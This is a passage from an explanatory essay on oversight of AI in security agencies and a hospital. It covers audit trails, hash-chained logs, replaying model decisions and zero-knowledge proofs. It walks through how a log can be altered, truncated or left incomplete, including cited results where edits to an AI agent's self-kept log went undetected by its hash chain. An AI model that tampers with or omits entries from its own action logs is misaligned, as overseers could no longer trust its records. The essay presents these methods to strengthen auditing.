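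The general rules add little, because the surveillance they prohibit was already unlawful. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the American privacy group EPIC, accuses the memorandum of giving only "lip service" to constitutional rights. Much therefore depends on the governance policy, which should match the rules for civilian agencies "to the extent appropriate". Those rules require testing, monitoring and human oversight for high-impact uses. If the policy copies them, it will restore a good part of the 2024 framework. But the memorandum doesn't require anyone to publish the policy, so the public may not learn which tests an agency has to run.

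NSPM-11 is stricter about suppliers. Agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can materially change a model they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This gives an agency the protection against silent updates that the hospital lacks. The same passage requires that no company be able to disable a model or prevent its use, so the supplier can't act as a check on the agency. As far as the law permits, agency heads must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. They can grant exceptions of up to a year, but must report these to two of the president's advisers. The memorandum doesn't mention reporting them to Congress.

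In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects agencies to turn the memorandum's principles into contract requirements. If they do, some of the most specific rules may be in documents that only the agency and its supplier can read.

The administration argues that earlier rules slowed adoption through "undue bureaucracy" while rivals developed military AI with little regard for oversight or civil liberties. ExecutiveBiz, a trade publication, quotes CIA director John Ratcliffe as saying that a risk-free approach to new technology "doesn't exist". It also reports that the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025. A heavy procedure for each would take a lot of staff time. This workload supports lighter rules for translation tools more than dropping the tests for a model that helps choose targets.

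The memorandum also argues that the military already has an "unbroken chain of command and accountability". A chain of command provides accountability in Bovens's sense, but this one ends with the president, who has told everyone below him to adopt AI faster, so a commander who delays a useful model to test it is more likely to have to explain himself than one who doesn't.

### Britain and the Council of Europe

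Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, so its police and intelligence services mainly follow older laws, including those on data protection, human rights and equality. The Data Protection Act 2018 has a separate part for the intelligence services. Under it, people can ask an agency for the reasoning behind data processing when the agency applies the results to them. The AI Act doesn't give people this right against intelligence agencies.

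An agency can refuse if it needs an exemption to safeguard national security. A minister can sign a certificate that counts as conclusive evidence of that need. A person directly affected can appeal to a tribunal, which can quash the certificate if the minister had no reasonable grounds for it. Even with the exemption, the processing must be lawful. The data protection regulator publishes a record of certificates, omitting any text that would itself be a risk. These rules limit the exemption, but people are unlikely to appeal if they don't know that a model has ranked them as threats.

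The police have more specific advice in *Guidance for Implementing AI Accountability in Policing* (2025), from CENTRIC, a security research centre at Sheffield Hallam University. The guidance is aimed at chief officers, the staff who buy and manage AI, and oversight bodies. It sets out twelve principles and makes users of AI responsible for proving that their use is lawful. It also calls for more thorough accountability for face recognition and covert surveillance than for office software.

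Under its "compellability" principle, which deals directly with opaque systems, police forces should adopt policies and contracts that let an oversight body obtain information about a system without going to court. Under its "completeness" principle, the arrangements also cover partners and subcontractors, and people's rights should come first where the law has gaps.

The guidance isn't legally binding on its own, though, and its promise of openness is "subject to operational sensitivities". That condition is reasonable for a current investigation, but if the force alone decides what is sensitive, it could withhold records that would embarrass it. The principle of compellability could address this, since an oversight body could read the records even if the force doesn't publish them.

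The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty binds only states that ratify it, which must provide transparency, oversight and remedies suited to the risks. It doesn't cover national defence, and states don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, including the work of intelligence agencies. Those activities must still respect international human rights law and democratic institutions.

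### Can oversight be secret without being absent?

The EU's AI Act excludes national security uses partly because the EU's treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, which limits the EU's power to regulate intelligence agencies. The Act's preamble also cites the operational needs of national security work and the national rules that already cover it. For the armed forces, the preamble describes international law as the more suitable framework.

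Defenders of secrecy can also argue that an agency can be held to account by someone other than the public. If an agency published its search logs, an adversary could learn whom it was looking for, but a judge with a security clearance can read them without revealing anything to the adversary. The judge may also get better answers than the public would, because officials can be franker about a model's errors when they know their answers will stay confidential.

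The European Court of Human Rights took a similar view in a 2021 judgment on British surveillance. It accepted that a state may intercept messages in bulk and in secret, but required an independent body to authorise the interception before it begins, with supervision and independent review afterwards. The British rules in force at the time did not meet these requirements, partly because a minister authorised the interception. The judgment did not concern AI, but EU states and Britain must respect the same human rights convention when their agencies use an AI model.

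The AI Act shows how regulators can oversee systems whose details are kept secret. When a police or immigration authority builds its own high-risk system, the technical documents stay on its premises. Regulators can demand immediate access, but only staff with the right security clearance may read them. The regulator can also see police systems in the restricted register, which is closed to the public.

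This argument supports the restricted register much better than it supports Article 2(3). The risk of evasion is a good reason to keep a model's threshold secret, but not to stop recording it or to skip the tests. The EU's limited powers explain why the Act doesn't impose these duties on intelligence agencies, but each member state could impose them and give the records to its own inspectors. The Act doesn't require states to do so, and a country with a weak watchdog can leave its agencies' models without any outside check.

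Secret oversight also keeps the public from telling a diligent inspector from an idle one, a drawback its defenders tend to leave out. People who suspect surveillance need somewhere to complain without first proving that it happened. Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal accepts such complaints and can examine secret evidence in closed hearings. Someone wrongly flagged by an agency's model can therefore win without seeing the evidence, but only if the agency kept a record for the tribunal to read. If the tribunal doesn't uphold a complaint, it normally won't say whether there was any surveillance.

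## Which records let an outsider reconstruct a decision?

A tribunal, a regulator or a hospital board can judge a past alert only from records made at the time. An audit trail records what the model received, what it produced and what people then did, in enough detail for an outsider to retrace the decision.

### What to write down about one alert

Suppose the hospital's board asks, six months later, why the contractor lost his place on the list of approved firms. Each item in the audit trail answers a different question about his alert:

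| Item | Example | Question it answers | What stays open without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, or its fingerprint | The program, or a hash of it | What did the model score? | Whether the program he now hands over is the one he sent |
| Model and configuration version | Detector 4.2, settings of 3 March | Which model scored it? | Whether an update caused the error or has since fixed it |
| Threshold | 0.80 | Why did this score raise an alert? | Whether the alert followed the hospital's own rule |
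| Output | 0.87 | How close was it? | Whether the file barely crossed the threshold |
| What the analyst saw | The word "high", without the score | What could she have known? | Whether she ignored a reason for doubt or never saw it |
| What she did, and when | Opened the alert at 10:02, passed it on at 10:03 | Did anybody check? | Whether she ran the program or only clicked |
| Later corrections | "Harmless", 9 March, sent to purchasing | Who learned of the mistake, and when? | Whether the manager struck him off before or after the hospital knew |

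A hash is a fixed-length number that a standard formula calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the number. The hospital can therefore delete the program, keep its hash, and later check whether a copy is identical to the original.

Even with all seven items, the board can't tell what the analyst understood when she clicked.

### Deciding in advance what would settle the matter

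The hospital might tell the board that "a person reviews every alert". In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can check such a claim until it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and the rule for reaching a verdict. Zhao and colleagues also point out that the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to build in logging but doesn't say which records settle a given claim.

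A checkable version would be, "In March, an analyst ran every quarantined program in a test environment before anybody acted against its sender, as version 3 of our policy requires." One well-documented exception would contradict this claim. To support it, the hospital needs evidence that the records cover every case and that each case complied. With neither, the auditor can't decide whether the claim is true and should name the missing record.

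Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with an invented firm that claims its AI agent emails documents only after a person has approved the recipient and the attachment. A separate server records the approvals. One email went out after somebody clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window, but the server had recorded no approval for it, which contradicts the firm's claim. For another email, the firm had lost the server's log for that hour. The researchers call that case undecidable, because the approval may have existed, and treat the lost log as a separate fault.

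This is fair to a firm with a failed disk, but it would also let a firm that deletes an embarrassing log escape with a finding of "undecidable". *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) mentions a stricter approach, in which an overseer assumes the worst about missing evidence. American courts may do this when somebody destroys electronic records to keep them from the other side. It seems right when only the disputed hour is missing and the organisation can't explain why.

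### How a hash chain exposes an edit

An organisation can also keep a log and quietly change it. In a hash chain, each entry's hash depends on the entry and the previous entry's hash, so changing one entry changes every later hash.

A toy formula shows how this works. Add the previous hash to the new entry, square the result and keep the last three digits. Suppose the detector scores three files at 0.12, 0.87 and 0.35, and the log stores the scores as 12, 87 and 35. The first entry has no predecessor, so it starts from 0:

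1. 0 + 12 = 12, and 12² = 144. The first hash is 144.
2. 144 + 87 = 231, and 231² = 53,361. The second hash is 361.
3. 361 + 35 = 396, and 396² = 156,816. The third hash is 816.

The second file turns out to be a real attack, and an analyst had closed the alert about it. To protect her, an engineer changes the file's recorded score from 0.87 to 0.78. The threshold is 0.80, so it now looks as if the detector missed the attack and nobody got an alert.

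An auditor recalculates the chain. For the second entry she gets 144 + 78 = 222, and 222² = 49,284, so the hash should be 284. The log has 361, so she knows somebody changed the log. If the engineer also replaces the 361 with 284, the third entry's hash no longer matches, because 284 + 35 = 319, and 319² = 101,761, which gives 761 instead of the recorded 816.

A forger could easily find other numbers that fit the toy formula. Real systems use formulas such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system for controlling what AI agents may do. The system also includes each entry's position in the hash calculation, so a check can report a gap in the numbering.

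The method takes little computing time. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports that its hash-chained log takes tens of microseconds per event. At 50 microseconds each, the 10 million events the hospital's sensors record in a day would take about eight minutes of computing.

### Why an outsider must hold the latest hash

If the engineer controls the whole log, he can also change the third hash to 761, which makes the chain consistent. Then only somebody who already has the number 816 can tell that it is a forgery.

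He could also delete the third entry and leave the first two unchanged. *BioFirewall* (2026) explains that the beginning of a valid chain is always a valid chain, so to detect this an outsider needs the number of entries as well as the latest hash. *PerceptFence* (2026), which describes a privacy tool for screen-sharing assistants, acknowledges that the tool's chain check accepts even an empty log.

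The hospital could file both numbers with its regulator, its auditor or a commercial time-stamping service. The recipient learns nothing useful about the entries if the hash is a proper one. An intelligence agency might not want to reveal even how many entries it makes, but it could file the numbers with an inspector with a security clearance.

Whoever controls the log can still rewrite anything added since the hash was last lodged. If the hospital lodges its hash at midnight and the engineer hears of the attack at noon, he can alter that morning's entries without leaving a trace. Lodging the hash every hour would leave him much less time.

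### Events that never reached the log

A hash chain protects only the entries written into it. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers left out or invented events in the log that an agent's own software keeps. The log's hash chain revealed none of the 28 changes, but a second log kept outside that software revealed them all.

Omissions also happen without bad intent. *Hearsay* (2026) examined 395 records that agent software had written about its own runs and found 33 that would mislead a reader, many because the software had dropped some of the agent's requests to use a tool.

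So somebody else has to keep a second record. The hospital's mail server already lists every attachment it delivers. If it delivered 1,000 attachments one day and the detector logged 998, two may have bypassed the detector. If the detector's log contains a file that the mail server never handled, somebody may have invented the entry. In the example from Zhao and colleagues, the agent's signed log listed three emails, but the firm's mail gateway had sent four. The auditor still couldn't tell who had sent the fourth, because a person might have used the agent's account.

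### Why a second run may give a different answer

A reviewer who has the input and the right version of the model can also run the model again. If the supplier kept the old version, EMBER's model should return 0.87 every time.

Many products also use live data. Suppose the detector's score depends partly on how many other customers received the same file that morning. That number will be different in six months, so the log has to contain the number and not just the name of the database it came from.

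Language models add a further difficulty because the same request can produce different answers. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculate a probability for each candidate. When a setting called temperature is zero, the model always takes the most probable token, so the same request should produce the same answer. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported that the same request, sent to a large model 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

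The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the second 4 disappears in the same way. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. A hospital's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server was.

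This matters only when two tokens are almost equally likely. In an example from Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64% in another, and the two answers diverged from there. They tested four models on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One model's accuracy on competition maths problems varied with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. Using 32-bit numbers, which keep more digits than 16-bit ones, removed almost all the variation.

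*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) similarly finds that such differences are negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Replays are therefore probably least reliable for borderline verdicts, which are also the most likely to be disputed.

Suppliers can fix much of this. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. In a speed test on a smaller model, this raised the time for 1,000 short answers from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the method to SGLang, a program for running language models. A different chip or software version can still change the result, so the log should include the chip and software version used. If the temperature is above zero, the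 model chooses tokens partly at random, so the log should also include the seed, the number the software uses to generate those random choices.

Without such a fix, one replay proves little. If the log records the verdict "malicious" but a replay returns "harmless", the reviewer can repeat the request 1,000 times under varying loads. If "malicious" comes up 300 times, the log is believable. If it never comes up, the model probably returns it less than 0.3% of the time, by the same 3/*n* rule that applies to error-free tests, and the recorded input, version or verdict is probably wrong.

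### Fixing a secret rule in advance

Some outsiders aren't allowed to see the rule or the data, so they can't replay the decision. An airport that published its rule for choosing passengers to search would help smugglers avoid a search. But a passenger may reasonably wonder whether the rule picked her or an official chose her on a whim.

Kroll and colleagues propose a way to answer her without publishing the rule. The agency's software combines a document with a secret random key to produce a short number, called a commitment, which the agency publishes. Nobody can work out the document from the number. If the agency later reveals the document and the key, anyone can check that they match the number, and the agency can't substitute another document.

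For the passenger, the procedure would go like this:

1. Before the day's flights, the agency publishes a commitment to its rule.
2. When the software assesses her, the agency makes two more commitments, one to her data and one to the result ("search").
3. The agency publishes a proof that the rule in the first envelope, applied to the data in the second, gives the result in the third.
4. If she sues, a judge can order the agency to open the envelopes in private and can check the contents against the published numbers.

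The proof in step 3 is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A standard illustration uses two balls, one red and one green, and a man who can't tell those colours apart. When a woman claims that the balls differ, he hides them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and she says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she would have to guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, he is convinced that the balls differ but still doesn't know which one is red.

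Proofs about software turn the whole calculation into equations and store the evidence in a file that anyone can check. According to *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the auditor doesn't have to rerun the calculation.

The method also works for random searches. If the agency searches one passenger in twenty, an official could keep drawing random numbers until the draw picked someone he disliked. Kroll and colleagues propose that the agency commit to one number in advance and combine it with another that it doesn't control, such as one from a public draw. The software then derives every choice from the combined number, so a judge can repeat the selection.

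Other researchers have applied these tools to surveillance. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* describes a system in which judges, police and companies publish cryptographic commitments to their surveillance actions, prove that these are consistent with each other, and calculate joint statistics without revealing individual cases. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* covers cases where the rules for access are also secret, and its design prevents officials from back-dating a record.

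An agency has to publish commitments to its decision rules before it makes its decisions. A commitment published after a passenger complains about a search doesn't show which rule was in force when she was searched.

### What a proof costs

Proofs for large models are still slow to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an existing system, zkLLM, on Llama-2-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters. The 183-kilobyte proof took 388.3 seconds to produce and 2.36 seconds to check.

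If the hospital's provider had a model of that size judge 10,100 alerts a day and proved every verdict, it would need about 45 such machines running around the clock. It would be better to make the commitments when each verdict is issued and produce a proof, which takes six and a half minutes, only if somebody disputes the verdict.

*Towards Verifiable AI* also presents a much faster method. The computer commits to all the intermediate results of a calculation, then reveals only those along a path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds, and checking the revealed results took about 12 milliseconds. But the checker also receives some of the model's settings, which a supplier with trade secrets may not accept, and the file grows to about 3.4 megabytes.

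Larger models take more computation to prove, and Llama-2-7B is small by current standards. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) splits the calculation into small blocks, proves each one and merges the proofs. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a network separately, so that many machines can share the work, and reports proofs of about 6.9 kilobytes per layer for fairly small networks. *ZKTorch* (2025) used a single server to prove results for every model in a standard benchmark of smaller models meant for local devices. EMBER's 100 trees should be even easier to prove.

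ZKTorch first converts a model to a coarser number format, with little loss of accuracy. The hospital would also have to use the converted model for its real verdicts, because otherwise the proof could be for a slightly different score from the one the hospital used.

### A valid proof of a bad decision

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a particular model turned a particular input into a particular output, but not that the model is accurate. Michigan's state police could have proved that their software returned Robert Williams's old licence photo for the blurry still from the shop, even though he was innocent.

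The input can also be wrong. A Miami bank once gave footage of the wrong customer to police, and a proof would only have made that mistake look more credible.

A proof also doesn't make a search lawful. If an intelligence analyst looks up a former partner, the system can still prove that it returned the right messages. Kroll and colleagues warn that a consistently applied rule can still be bad policy. They also admit a gap like the one in hash chains. In their main example, an American visa lottery, the government could prove that it drew the winners fairly from its list of entries, but would find it harder to prove that every entry belonged to a real applicant.

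Proofs can cover some questions of fairness. For instance, an agency could prove that a decision would have been the same if the person's sex had been different. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replied to Kroll and colleagues that technical tools alone can't prevent discrimination, because its causes often lie in society rather than in the code. A model that never sees anybody's ethnicity can still flag a neighbourhood where police have made more arrests because they patrol it more. Detecting this requires comparing results between groups of people, and a proof about a single decision can't replace that comparison.

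### The danger in the log itself

A complete log of the hospital's email would contain patients' names, diagnoses and test results. An attacker who stole it could also read the detector's scores and learn which disguised emails get past it. An intelligence agency's log would show whom the agency was watching. Keeping less therefore makes sense, but any deletion can remove evidence that somebody needs. South Wales Police, for example, couldn't compare error rates between ethnic groups because its system had deleted the faces of passers-by.

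Hashes reduce the conflict between keeping records and protecting personal data. *Mandato* (2026) describes a log that replaces sensitive values with commitments, which are hashes of each value combined with a secret random key. The organisation can later reveal one value without filling the log with personal data. Without the key, an attacker could recover many values by guessing. There are at most 10 billion ten-digit phone numbers, and a computer that calculates a million hashes a second can try them all in under three hours. Adding a long random key to each number makes this search infeasible.

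But an auditor can't replay a decision from a hash alone. If the hospital deletes the contractor's program, it has to ask him for a copy, and a criminal probably wouldn't supply one. aiAuthZ keeps the encrypted contents in the log for a fixed period and then erases them. Each entry's hash covers a fingerprint of the contents, so after the erasure an auditor can still verify the chain and see that a decision took place and how it ended.

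The hospital could combine these methods. For every file it scans, including the harmless ones, it could keep the hash, the score, the threshold and the model's version. At 100 bytes each, the records for a million files a month would need only 100 megabytes. When an attack that the model missed comes to light, an investigator can look up the malicious file and see that it scored 0.60. For files that raise an alert, the hospital would also keep an encrypted copy that nobody could open without a second person's consent. How long to keep the copies depends on how late complaints arrive. A month might be enough for a delayed invoice, but a contractor who was struck off might not find out until he loses his next bid, so his case may need a year or more.
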